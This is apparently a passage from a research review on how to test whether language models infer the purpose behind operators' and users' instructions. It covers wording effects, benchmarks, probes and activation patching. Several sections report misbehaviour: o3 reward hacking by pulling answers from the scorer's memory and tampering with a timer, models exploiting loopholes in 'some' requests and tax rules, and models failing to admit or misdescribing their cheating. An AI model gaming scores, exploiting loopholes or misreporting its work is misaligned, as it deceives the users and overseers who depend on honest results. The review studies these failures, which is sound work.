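In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) varied the speaker. Models built structures from colored blocks, following instructions from two characters, Pia and Lisa, who both sometimes left out a color or a number. Pia's missing detail always matched the previous structure, but Lisa's matched in only 4 of 12 cases. The models could learn this from feedback after each attempt. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro became less confident about Lisa's incomplete instructions than about Pia's, while Claude Opus 4.5's confidence changed very little.

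In a second version, a correct structure earned 10 points, an incorrect one lost 10, and each question deducted 5. Assuming that Lisa's missing detail matched would lose 3.3 points on average, while asking her would earn 5. With Pia, assuming a match would earn 10 points and asking only 5, so a good strategy was to question Lisa and trust Pia. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions of either, Gemini asked each of them about 12, and Claude asked Lisa 9.5 on average and Pia 8.5. A model can evidently distinguish between speakers but hardly act on the difference, so a test with counterfactual operators should measure the referrals themselves.

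### Keeping the purpose and changing the wording

The reverse test keeps the operator and purpose the same and rewords the rule. The airline might say "Leave current weather conditions out of your answers" instead of "Do not discuss current weather conditions". A model that reacts to particular phrases might respond differently to the new wording, but a model that reads the rule literally or infers its purpose should not.

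Wording can greatly affect compliance even with simple rules. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models to use a given keyword exactly once in a short answer. Six models complied 77.4% of the time when the rule had a positive form, 55.3% when it was a direct prohibition, and 44.3% when it was phrased as something to avoid. The three forms of a similar rule about length were "Answer using exactly eight words", "Do not use more or fewer than eight words" and "Avoid using any number of words other than eight".

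Most answers that failed the keyword rule left the keyword out. In a wider group of seven models, the share of answers without the keyword rose from 23% with the positive form to 59% with the avoidance form. Some models may have treated a warning about how often to use the word as a warning against using it at all.

The effect varied widely between models. GPT-4o mini's compliance fell from 70% to 9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 88% to 91%. The word "avoid" was also not always the problem. In a test of the length rule with nine models, a positive instruction that put the number near the end reduced compliance from 54.9% to 36.7%, close to the 33.8% for avoidance. When the rule required output in JSON, a structured data format, the avoidance form had the highest compliance of the three.

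Zhan and colleagues also asked five people whether various forms of the length rule required an exact number of words. All five always said yes for two of the forms, but the models' compliance with those two differed by 12.2 points. The researchers did not run this check on the keyword rule, so people might have found its avoidance form confusing too.

None of these rules has an unstated purpose, and a model may understand a rule but fail to follow it. The results still matter for tests of counterfactual operators, because rewording alone moved compliance with the keyword rule by 33 points, almost as much as the invented 37-point effect. Both operators should therefore use exactly the same instruction, and the tester should repeat the whole comparison with several versions of it, since an effect that appears with only one version may be a quirk of that version.

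Some rewordings also change the instruction's likely purpose. "We accept no responsibility for weather information" suggests a concern about liability, while "Weather information is for subscribers" suggests one about sales. A model that infers intent should respond to that difference. Testers could first ask people what reason each wording suggests.

The two tests together separate several kinds of assistant.

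| Assistant | Same rule, different operator | Same purpose, different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts to phrases in the rule | Same answer | Answer may change |
| Literal reader | Same answer | Same answer |
| Purpose reader | Answer changes if the purposes require it | Same answer |
| Relies on stereotypes of businesses | Answer may change | Same answer |

The main weakness of this design is that an assistant relying on stereotypes of businesses can produce the same results as one that infers the operator's purpose.

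### What a description of the operator adds

Changing the operator also changes the keywords in the prompt, because the operator's description has to change. A model might have learned from customer-service transcripts that airlines refer people to outside sources and that sellers of information do not. If this habit became stronger whenever a system prompt restricted the topic, subtracting the results obtained without the instruction would not remove its effect.

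A description of the operator can affect a model's work even when it is irrelevant to the task. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike gave 50 coding tasks to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and varied the description of who the code was for. With no description, 19% of the code had security vulnerabilities. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike does not know the cause, but suggests that training on political values may have taught the model negative associations with certain words. The model's behavior depended on the operator, but it is very unlikely that this was because the model had worked out what the operator wanted.

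A description can also lead a model to fill in facts that nobody stated. In *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), models played users who discussed a book or film with an AI agent. The researchers specified each user's age and sex, and told the agent to be positive or negative about the work. They then asked the simulated users about their race, political party and other traits. A conversation about a book should not change a person's race, yet the distribution of answers often differed between the positive and negative conditions. The models had apparently simulated different people depending on the conversation.

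*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) described the same problem earlier. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) recounts one of its examples, in which a model was given a product price of $8 instead of $5 and assumed that competitors' prices and past prices had changed too. Similarly, a model might assume that a forecast seller has live weather data and an airline does not. It could then refer the airline's passengers elsewhere because of that assumption, without considering delays.

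Lin and colleagues looked for such assumptions with negative controls, which are questions whose answers should stay the same when the condition changes. They measured the difference between two sets of answers like this:

distance = ½ × the sum of the absolute differences in how often each answer occurs

Suppose the tester intends neither operator's assistant to have live data, and asks the model in a separate conversation whether each one does. If the model answers no 90% of the time for the airline and 30% of the time for the seller, and yes otherwise, the distance is ½ × (60 + 60) = 60 points. The operators then differ in more than their purposes, and the tester should state in both system prompts that the assistant has no live data.

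Adding background does not always help. When Lin and colleagues added general details about the simulated users, such as income and education, the distance sometimes grew. Details closely related to the experiment usually reduced it. *From Prompts to Constructs* warns that stating background facts can also make them artificially prominent, so the tester should add only the ones that matter.

### Controls for stereotypes

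An invented company name prevents a model from relying on what it learned about a real company, but not on what it learned about that type of business. Nexara is invented, for example, but chief executives and bonuses are familiar. A better control gives familiar businesses unusual purposes, so that relying on a stereotype and inferring the likely purpose lead to different answers.

| Operator | Clue in the system prompt | Likely purpose of the weather rule | Does a free referral fit it? |
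|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Passengers have complained about wrong guesses about delays | Avoid seeming to predict delays | Yes |
| Airline | The airline sells a premium forecast to travelers | Protect a paid product | No |
| Forecast seller | The company sells forecasts to the public | Protect a paid product | No |
| Forecast seller | The company sells only to shipping lines, and its help desk has misquoted storm warnings to the public | Avoid giving people wrong warnings | Yes |

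A model that relies on a simple stereotype about each type of business would behave the same way for both airlines, and the same way for both sellers. A model that uses the purpose should give the referral for one airline and one seller and withhold it for the other two. The prompts contain only clues to the purpose, because stating it would test only whether the model can apply it. People should also check the clues, since the test is unfair if most readers would not draw the intended conclusion from them.

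The clues also contain keywords, such as "sells" and "premium". A test can control for these by describing an invented company in two ways that use exactly the same words, such as "Norrel sells flights to people who get forecasts elsewhere" and "Norrel sells forecasts to people who get flights elsewhere". A heuristic that only checks which words are present cannot distinguish the two descriptions. A model has to work out what Norrel sells, though it could still then apply a stereotype.

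The tester also needs many pairs of operators. A thousand answers about one airline and one forecast seller give a precise estimate for that pair, but the result might depend on an odd feature of either description. Twenty varied pairs with 50 answers each would be much better evidence about how the model treats operators in general.

A small effect would not prove that the model had missed the seller's purpose. Perhaps the model understands that the seller would rather it not mention a free service, but mentions it anyway to help the user. The tester could check for this with a question where the seller's purpose conflicts less with the user's interests, such as a request to compare the company's forecasts with a rival's paid ones.

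A large effect could still come from a more general heuristic, such as "if the prompt restricts a topic, don't recommend free alternatives to anything the business sells to the public". That heuristic would produce the expected answers for all four operators in the table. To test for it, one could invent a business with no product to protect, such as a free game in which players guess tomorrow's weather without outside help. If the game's system prompt contains the same weather rule, the rule's likely purpose is to keep the help desk from giving hints. Referring a player to a forecast would defeat that purpose, but a model using only the heuristic would have no reason to withhold the referral.

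## Comparing what a model says with what it does

Suppose the assistant for the weather-guessing game sends a player to a forecast. It may have missed the reason for the rule. It may have realized that the owner wants no hints and helped the player anyway, or decided to withhold the forecast and then linked to a help page that displays one. To succeed, a model has to infer the purpose, decide to serve it, and carry out that decision. A pass rate merges all three:

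pass rate = share of purposes inferred × share of those it decides to serve × share of those decisions it carries out

Imagine a model that infers 50% of purposes, decides to serve 98% of those, and carries out 98% of its decisions. Another infers 98% but manages only 70% at each later step. Both pass about 48% of the time. Better inference could nearly double the pass rate of the model that infers half the purposes, but would barely help the other one. (The formula ignores heuristics, which can produce a pass without any inference.)

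A tester can ask the model what the rule is for and compare the reply with what the model did. But a correct reply does not show that the model used that purpose when it acted. For example, the dispatch models' descriptions of the Charter stayed almost the same after contrary examples had reversed most of their choices.

### One score for three steps

In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 requests involving an iPhone simulated by a language model. Each request left out something the user would expect, such as checking for a backup before deleting a file. The tested model could discover what was needed by looking through the phone's settings, apps and files.

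In one case, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. The model should switch the phone to mono, so that both earbuds carry the full sound, and center the balance, which is set far to one side. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the model must then restart it. A model that did everything except restart the podcast would fail the whole case, even though it had clearly understood what the two listeners needed.

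GPT-5.2 Pro scored best, meeting every requirement in 48.3% of cases and an average of 72.7% of the requirements per case. On *Implicit intelligence* (2026), a leaderboard that the researchers' company, Labelbox, updated in March, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first with 53.2%. The later Claude Opus 4.7 scored 45.9%, though the margins of error on these scores are almost seven points.

The scores are low partly by design. During development, whenever a leading model solved a case, an automated process made the case harder and tried again. The researchers then kept a case only if at least one leading model scored 70% or less on it and at least one scored 100%. The results therefore compare models on difficult cases and do not estimate how often an assistant misses unstated needs in ordinary use.

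Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also examined 156 attempts in which the model met only some of the requirements, although it could have found the information it lacked. Models often acted without exploring enough, turned on a feature but left a related setting wrong, or changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary. It is unclear which step failed in these attempts. A model that never opened the calendar may have failed to infer that the user would mind a scheduling conflict, or it may have inferred this and still not checked.

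A tester could find out with a scenario like one of Labelbox's, in which a user asks the model to delete old interview recordings to free up space. Four of the six recordings are past a 90-day retention limit, but two of those four belong to unfinished tasks in the Reminders app. GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 deleted all four. Gemini 3 Flash, which scored only 30.2% overall, checked Reminders and kept the two that the user still needed.

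The tester could repeat the request and mention the unfinished tasks. If the model now keeps the two recordings, it probably hadn't checked for unfinished tasks the first time. If it still deletes all four, the tester could ask in a new conversation whether the user would want to keep those two. A yes would suggest that the model can infer the user's wish but gives priority to the retention limit.

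Newer benchmarks also score the steps together. Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark of legal work, tests whether models can work out what a client needs and carry the matter through to a usable document. GPT-6.2 Astra's single score of 41.4% could reflect trouble with either step.

Reading individual attempts can reveal more than scores do. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by ARC Prize, models have to work out unfamiliar, game-like environments. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game based on mirror reflection. GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but never committed to it, and went on to consider Tetris, Frogger and other games. Claude Opus 4.7's weakness was different: it settled confidently on a wrong theory. A failed game gets the same score in either case, even though GPT-5.5 had already found the right idea.

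### Knowing what "some" means

In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) measured inference and action separately. In their main test, they used the system prompt to tell a model to keep as many of its objects as possible but to comply with the user's requests. The user then asked for "some" of them. Giving several objects was the cooperative response, and giving none broke the instructions. Giving one was a loophole, because it arguably met the request but ignored what the user almost certainly meant.

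Llama-3.1-70B gave only one object in 318 of 480 trials, or about two-thirds. In a separate multiple-choice version, the researchers asked whether the user wanted one object or more than one, and the model answered "more than one" every time. Misunderstanding the word therefore doesn't explain why it gave only one. Gemini 2.0 Flash also used the loophole, while most other models gave several objects despite having the same goal.

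A model could have reached the perfect score on the meaning question from general knowledge of how people use "some", without considering this particular user. Even a model with 3 billion parameters scored 100%.

The system prompt gave Llama the goal of keeping the objects, so the operator and the user wanted different things. By giving one object, Llama served the operator's stated goal and satisfied the wording of the user's request. The experiment is good evidence that a model can identify what a user means and not act on it, but it does not show that a model failed to infer or serve an operator's purpose.

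Choi and colleagues also varied the number of objects from 10 to 10,000, and their value from that of paper clips to that of sports cars. They expected models to be more generous with plentiful or cheap objects, as people probably would be. The models that used the loophole gave one object regardless. This could come from a fixed response, such as "if the prompt says to keep things and the user asks for some, give one", or from careful reasoning about the goal, since the instruction to keep as many as possible made no exception for paper clips. The result is mainly evidence against the idea that these models weighed an object's value against the user's disappointment.

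In another test, a rule could have two meanings depending on how the reader grouped its words. For example, a tax law taxes anyone who "lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity" at 30%, and everyone else at 10%. A client is an unmarried New Yorker who has donated to charity.

| How the model groups the conditions | Original rates | Reversed rates |
|---|---|---|
| (Texas and married) or donated | 30% | 10% |
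| Texas and (married or donated) | 10% | 30% |

Each law appeared a second time with the rates reversed. A model that always grouped the words in the same way would get the lower rate in one version and the higher rate in the other. Choi and colleagues put the chosen rates on a common scale:

score = 100 × (chosen rate − lower rate) ÷ (higher rate − lower rate)

A fixed grouping gives an average of 50, while a model that always chose the more favorable reading would score 0. In a matching card game, where the aim was to earn points, the same model would score 100. The larger models tended to favor the better payoff. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most among the commercial models, but it was far from consistent.

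The reversed pairs rule out a fixed habit of grouping words, but not the possibility that a model just chooses the better number, so the researchers also included cases where both readings led to the worse payoff. Claude accepted the worse payoff in 93% of these card games and almost all of these tax cases. By contrast, the smallest model seemed to exploit some tax loopholes, but mostly because it picked the lower rate without respecting the rules.

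Asking about intent worked less well here. Claude said only 38% of the time that the government would prefer the client to pay the higher rate, and Llama-3.1-70B said so only 7% of the time. Some models reasoned that high taxes would hurt the economy. If a model thinks the government wants people to pay less, choosing the lower rate does not go against the intent it inferred. In the card game, the larger models almost always recognized that the opponent would prefer them to get fewer points. But the opponent's wish to win is not the purpose of the game's rules, and a model can search for a favorable reading of the rules without considering why they were written.

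The last test used 36 stories by the psychologist Sophie Bridgers and colleagues. In one, a boss, coworker or subordinate asks a worker to put "some paper" in the printer. The worker can fill it, use a loophole by adding a single sheet, or refuse. People's use of loopholes depends on their relationship to the person asking, since annoying a boss can have consequences, but the models' choices did not vary consistently with the relationship. This is another sign of a fixed response, although a model answering one question about a story faces no consequences for annoying the boss.

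Choi and colleagues conclude that the strongest models exploit loopholes by reasoning about ambiguity and competing goals. They base this partly on the models' written reasoning, such as Llama's explanation that one pencil was the smallest number that could count as "some". But they acknowledge that they cannot know whether such reasoning faithfully explains the behavior.

### Asking a model about its own cheating

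Similar questions arise when models cheat on programming tasks by reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting how the score is calculated instead of doing the task. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), the AI evaluation organization METR described several cases involving OpenAI's o3. In one, METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Instead, o3 wrote code that found the correct answer in the scoring system's memory, returned it, and interfered with the timer.

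METR then asked o3 ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered no every time. But after hacks on some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions fit the user's intention. METR concluded that models like o3 can understand what users want and still not do it.

The ten replies all concerned one plan, so they show that o3 judged that plan consistently, not that it usually recognized its own cheating. The question may also have prompted o3 to recognize the cheating, since someone who asks whether a plan fits the user's intention probably has doubts about it. The plan was also visible to o3 when it replied, and o3 may not have considered the user's intention at all while writing the code.

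Another METR experiment gives better evidence about whether o3 acted on the user's intention. On a different task, METR added a line to the prompt telling o3 either to solve the task in the intended way or not to cheat. Over 20 runs with each version, the added line made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. If o3 had cheated because it did not know what the user wanted, telling it should have helped. The result suggests that o3 knew what the user wanted but did not act on it, although a model can also overlook a line in a long prompt.

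More recent tests of this kind give mixed results. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes a task that put the model in a sales job on the last day of the quarter, when it could meet its quota only by recording invalid sales. Forbidding this reduced cheating almost to zero. In coding tasks where one of the automated tests was wrong, forbidding the model to write code just to pass that test helped much less. The sales result is what we would expect if models had not realized that invalid sales were off limits, or had given this little weight until somebody mentioned it.

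Newer models do not consistently give answers like o3's. In July 2026, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that models asked about their attempted cheating often failed to acknowledge it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged it, they often described it as allowed. UK AISI suggests that some of these replies may reflect genuine misunderstanding, in which case the models failed at the first step, inferring what the user wanted.

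Another possibility is that training changed how the models judge cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) provides some evidence that it can. The researchers showed models examples of reward hacking and asked questions such as how the developers would react. A version of Llama with further training on synthetic documents judged the hacks more favorably than the original model did, both when the hack appeared as the model's own answer and when the researchers attributed it to another AI. A model can evidently answer such questions by judging the text in front of it, without any record of why it acted.

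Researchers can avoid asking a leading question by reading what models write while they work. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and collected 681 runs in which models took them. In 59.3% of these runs, the model identified the shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. In 42.7%, it identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy. The models in this second group had noticed the feature they were exploiting, but they may not have concluded that the user would object.

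*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) argues that hacks in its games were intentional. Models sometimes acknowledged the rules before breaking them, and a model that cheated once almost always cheated again. The repetition makes an accident unlikely, but it is poor evidence against a learned heuristic, which would also produce the same hack repeatedly.

Developers can train models to report their failures more reliably. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that wrote a separate report after its answer. The report listed the explicit and implicit instructions that applied and assessed whether the answer followed them in letter and spirit. During training, the reward for the report depended only on its honesty, and admitting a violation did not reduce the reward for the main answer.

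In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. Almost all of these omissions happened because the model was confused about the instructions or had not noticed its mistake. A good confession can therefore help show whether the model missed an instruction's purpose or recognized it and did not serve it. But the model still makes this judgment after it answers, so it could accurately report that it had followed the spirit of the airline's rule even if it had not used the rule's purpose to arrive at its answer.

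Cheating rates alone do not separate the steps either. NIST, the US standards agency, counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, and does not try to establish whether the model understood that intent. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model that METR had tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That improvement could come from understanding users better, caring more about scoring honestly, or learning to avoid particular hacks.

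### Correct answers from unintended rules

A model can also succeed without finding the idea a test was meant to measure. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied this with 480 visual puzzles that test simple concepts, such as "above and below" or "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid.

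Three models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each color. They had to give both the finished grid and the rule. The researchers sorted the rules into three categories:

- **Correct and intended:** the rule fits the examples and uses the concept that the puzzle's makers had in mind.
- **Correct but unintended:** the rule fits the examples in some other way.
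- **Incorrect:** the rule does not fit the examples.

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the color in the middle. Claude instead described a rule: find the least common digits, sort them, and choose the second smallest. This rule fit the examples and happened to give the right answer, but the digits were only labels for colors, so relabeling the colors could have made it fail.

The table gives the share of puzzles each solver got right and the kind of rule they stated for those correct answers. The models could run Python code. The figures for people come from an earlier study in which they saw the grids as images.

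| | Puzzles solved | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. The size of this gap is uncertain because the researchers could not classify nearly a fifth of people's rules, often because they were unclear or missing. The human figure would be about 9% if the unclassified rules resembled the rest, and 26% if all of them were unintended or incorrect. Nobody has tested whether people would also look for patterns in the digits if they had to work from text.

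The models did much worse with images, but here their scores understated how often they found the intended rule. With Python available, o3 solved 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. Gemini solved 5.8% and stated the intended rule for 23.5%. Many errors came from misreading a grid's size or an object's position. A tester who looked only at the finished grids would have counted these errors as failures to find the rule.

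All of this depends on whether the stated rules describe how the models solved the puzzles. Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the model's grid more than 90% of the time, even when the grid was wrong. They regard this as evidence that the rules are reasonable proxies for the models' reasoning. But a model could produce a grid without using the rule and then state a rule that fits it. The rules also varied between attempts. When the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same category every time in only about 55% of cases.

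A small follow-up experiment tested whether a model depended on the digits. The researchers replaced each digit with a symbol, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1, which left the puzzles' logic unchanged. On a related set of puzzles called ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77% and 81% in two runs with digits to 63% and 67% with symbols. Unfamiliar symbols might make the grids harder to read for other reasons, but this is stronger evidence that the model relied on the digits than a rule it stated would be, because accuracy fell when the digits were replaced.

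Accuracy has since risen a great deal. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. These scores show that Claude Opus 5 can solve such puzzles, but they don't measure how often it uses the rules the puzzle makers intended.

### Whether a stated reason did any work

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the answer. A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, seems more promising than an explanation requested afterwards because it comes early enough to influence the answer, but it can still leave out factors that affected the answer.

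Researchers often compare a model's stated reasoning with its behavior by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers can check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites experiments in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on hints less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study that found reasoning models substantially more faithful than other models, though the study tested only hints that let the model please the user by agreeing.

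Faithfulness also depends on the task. According to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer. But a model may also reach an answer early and keep writing. This is a particular problem for rules like the airline's, because declining to discuss the weather doesn't require a long calculation. A model could reach that answer first and then write a sensible paragraph about delays.

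When a model mentions a purpose more often, that is weak evidence that it uses the purpose more. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues noticed that models trained by reinforcement learning to reason mentioned facts relevant to cheating more often. They could not tell whether these models considered such facts more or whether earlier versions had considered them without saying so.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out three conditions for faithful reasoning. Suppose the airline's assistant writes, "The airline doesn't want to seem to predict delays", and then declines to say whether tonight's flight will be on time.

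- **Sufficiency:** the reasoning makes the answer more predictable. A reader who saw only the sentence about delays could guess that the assistant would decline.
- **Completeness:** the reasoning includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer. If the assistant declined partly because the passenger sounded angry, the sentence is incomplete.
- **Necessity:** changing the reasoning changes the answer. If the assistant would decline whatever it had written, the sentence did no work.

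An explanation written to justify an answer can easily pass the test of sufficiency, because a good justification fits its answer, but the test of necessity is harder for it to pass. The tester could replace the assistant's sentence about the rule's purpose with "The airline only wants to avoid giving outdated temperatures" and let the assistant continue from there. Given that purpose, the assistant has no reason to avoid the question about tonight's flight, but it does have a reason to avoid the one about sandals. If its answers to both questions change accordingly, its written estimate of the purpose affects what it does.

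A drawback of editing the reasoning is that the model then continues from words it did not choose. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes changing the situation instead. The tester notes which factors the model called decisive, writes a new prompt that changes those factors, and checks whether the model's behavior changes as its explanation implies. If the airline's assistant says it declined because of the worry about delays, the new prompt could state that the airline welcomes delay predictions and bans weather talk only because its temperature data are old. If the assistant still refuses and gives the same reason, its explanation does not match its behavior.

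This test uses the counterfactual operator again, this time to change the purpose given in the model's own explanation. It can catch a false explanation even if the tester doesn't know what caused the answer, but it cannot show that the model went through the steps it described, since a heuristic that responds to words such as "delay" could change the answer in the same way. When a model answers without writing any reasoning, the tester has nothing to edit and has to look for the model's estimate of the purpose in its activations.

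## Evidence from the model's activations

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, often thousands long, and revises these lists in a series of steps called layers. The numbers it computes while producing an answer are its activations. If an airline bans its assistant from discussing the weather, and the model's estimate of the reason affects its reply, the activations must contain information about that reason even when the model never writes it down. Researchers can look for this information by reading the activations or by changing them.

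### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. A researcher could build one for the purpose of the weather rule as follows:

1. Write many system prompts that ban talk of the weather, half from operators who don't want to seem to predict delays and half from operators who sell forecasts.
2. Run the model on each prompt and save the activations at one layer and one position, such as the last token before the reply.
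3. Fit the classifier to tell the two purposes apart.
4. Test it on prompts left out of the fitting.

The most common kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

A positive score could mean "delays" and a negative one "paid forecasts". The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and moving the activations along it raises the score.

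An accurate probe shows that someone could recover the purpose from the activations, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this field, explains that a probe may pick up something that merely accompanies the property it is meant to detect, that later layers may ignore the property, and that a flexible enough probe can succeed by fitting noise. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a clear case of unused information. On a task with about 50 possible answers, a probe of the last layer recovered the right answer in 74% of the trials where the model had given a wrong one.

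Activation patching tests whether a model uses information contained in its activations. Researchers save the activations from one prompt, run the model on another prompt with some of its activations replaced by the saved ones, and check whether the answer changes. For example, they could copy activations from the forecast seller's prompt into the airline's and see whether the assistant stops referring passengers to a free weather service. Copying all the activations would also carry over the rest of the seller's description, so researchers often replace only the part that lies along one direction.

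Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, used this kind of patch to check probes that read people's birth years from Llama-2-7B. For example, in a prompt about someone born in the 1920s, they replaced the part of the activations along the probe's direction with the value for someone born in the 1980s. If the model used that direction, its predicted decade should have moved toward the 1980s.

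The probe with the smallest reading error failed this test, because its patches left an average squared error of 13.7, the same as with no patch. A probe fitted with a penalty on large weights read the birth years less precisely, but its patches reduced the error to 7.1. Patches along a direction chosen only for its effect on the answer reduced it to 6.4.

The reason lies in how the fitting sets the weights. For directions along which the activations vary independently of each other, the formula is:

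weight = covariance with the birth year ÷ (variance of the activations + penalty)

Suppose the activations along a direction the model uses have a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the probe's target. Without a penalty, the probe gives that direction a weight of 0.25. Along another direction, which the model ignores, the variance is only 0.0001 and the covariance is, by chance, also 0.0001. That direction gets a weight of 1, four times as large. A penalty of 0.1 changes the two weights to about 0.24 and 0.001. A penalty makes the probe much more likely to find the direction the model uses, but doesn't guarantee it.

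The same problem affects probes for more abstract properties. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a probe that detects whether Gemma-2-9B-Instruct is processing a true or false statement. The study split the model's activations into features, which are recurring patterns found by a separate network called a sparse autoencoder. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behavior flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

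### What the sender wanted

In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) probed a model's activations for what people want when they share their work, which is close to an instruction's purpose. In each message, someone presents one of 60 things they have made and wants either recognition or a critical evaluation. The opening clause shows which one they want, for instance by expressing pride or asking to hear the flaws. The ending is the same for both goals, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Kwon read the activations after this shared ending, just before the model's reply.

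Each goal had eight phrasings. The probe was trained on seven and tested on the eighth, so it could not succeed by memorizing phrases. The baseline was a second classifier whose only input was which words each message contained.

| What the probe had to read | Models | Probe | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition or evaluation, stated in a new phrasing | 6 | 100% | 46–48% |
| The same, with both goals phrased as requests | 4 | 90–100% | 69% |
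| Recognition or evaluation, only implied | 6 | 87–95% | 65% |
| Support or help with a difficulty, only implied | 6 | 71–86% | 57% |

The second row addresses the objection that the probe only detected whether the sender made a request. The third row matters most for intent inference. In its messages, the sender never states a preference, but says that the object is a birthday present for their mother, which suggests recognition, or that it is going in a portfolio, which suggests scrutiny.

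A birthday present also sounds warmer than a portfolio, so the probe might have been detecting emotional tone. Kwon therefore wrote warm and neutral messages for both goals, trained a probe on the warm ones and tested it on the neutral ones. Its accuracy was 63% to 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. The 83% result is good evidence that the probe detected more than warmth, but the 63% result, for Llama-3.1-8B, is not much better than chance.

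The models' replies reflected the sender's goal less reliably than their activations did. Three of the six models gave unsolicited feedback to 35% to 43% of senders who wanted recognition, compared with 7% to 18% for the other three. The weaker three models' replies still varied with the goal, since they offered feedback to 68% to 80% of senders who wanted an evaluation.

Kwon then steered the models by adding a direction to their activations as they wrote. Steering toward recognition raised the share of replies without unsolicited feedback from 65% to 98% in Qwen2.5-3B, from 60% to 95% in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 57% to 85% in Llama-3.1-8B. In a smaller test on the two Qwen models, none of 48 random directions of the same size had as large an effect. An explicit instruction about the sender's goal worked about as well as steering in Qwen2.5-3B (93%), but telling the model to consider what the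 person was looking for reduced the rate to 45%.

It is less clear what the steering altered. When people had asked for blunt criticism, the same steering cut the rate of feedback from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model, from 80% to 12% in the other, and from 68% to 42% in Llama. Steering may have overwritten the model's estimate of what the sender wanted, or it may have simply suppressed feedback. Kwon argues against the second explanation because the steering direction is nearly perpendicular to the direction that separates replies with feedback from replies without it. This is weak evidence, since most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and two quite different directions could both suppress feedback. A more informative test would steer toward recognition and measure another behavior that the goal should affect, such as whether the model asks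 how the birdhouse came about.

Most of the steering tests also used goals that the sender had stated. The exception was a set of 23 messages that Kwon wrote without templates, such as one from a person who had been sober for six months and wanted to tell someone. Steering raised the rate from 62% to 100% on these messages, but Kwon regards this only as a rough check. For support and help, random directions changed the replies as much as the learned direction did, so there was no sign that the model used the learned one.

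The activations therefore provide good evidence that models represent what people mean, but weaker evidence that they infer it, as the title claims. A model could have learned from many examples that people with portfolios want criticism, and a probe would detect the result of that association as easily as the result of reasoning about the sender.

### An answer from neither story

Patching can give stronger evidence when one theory of how a model reaches its answers predicts a result that other theories don't. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) reports such a result from a study of how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about what characters in a story believe.

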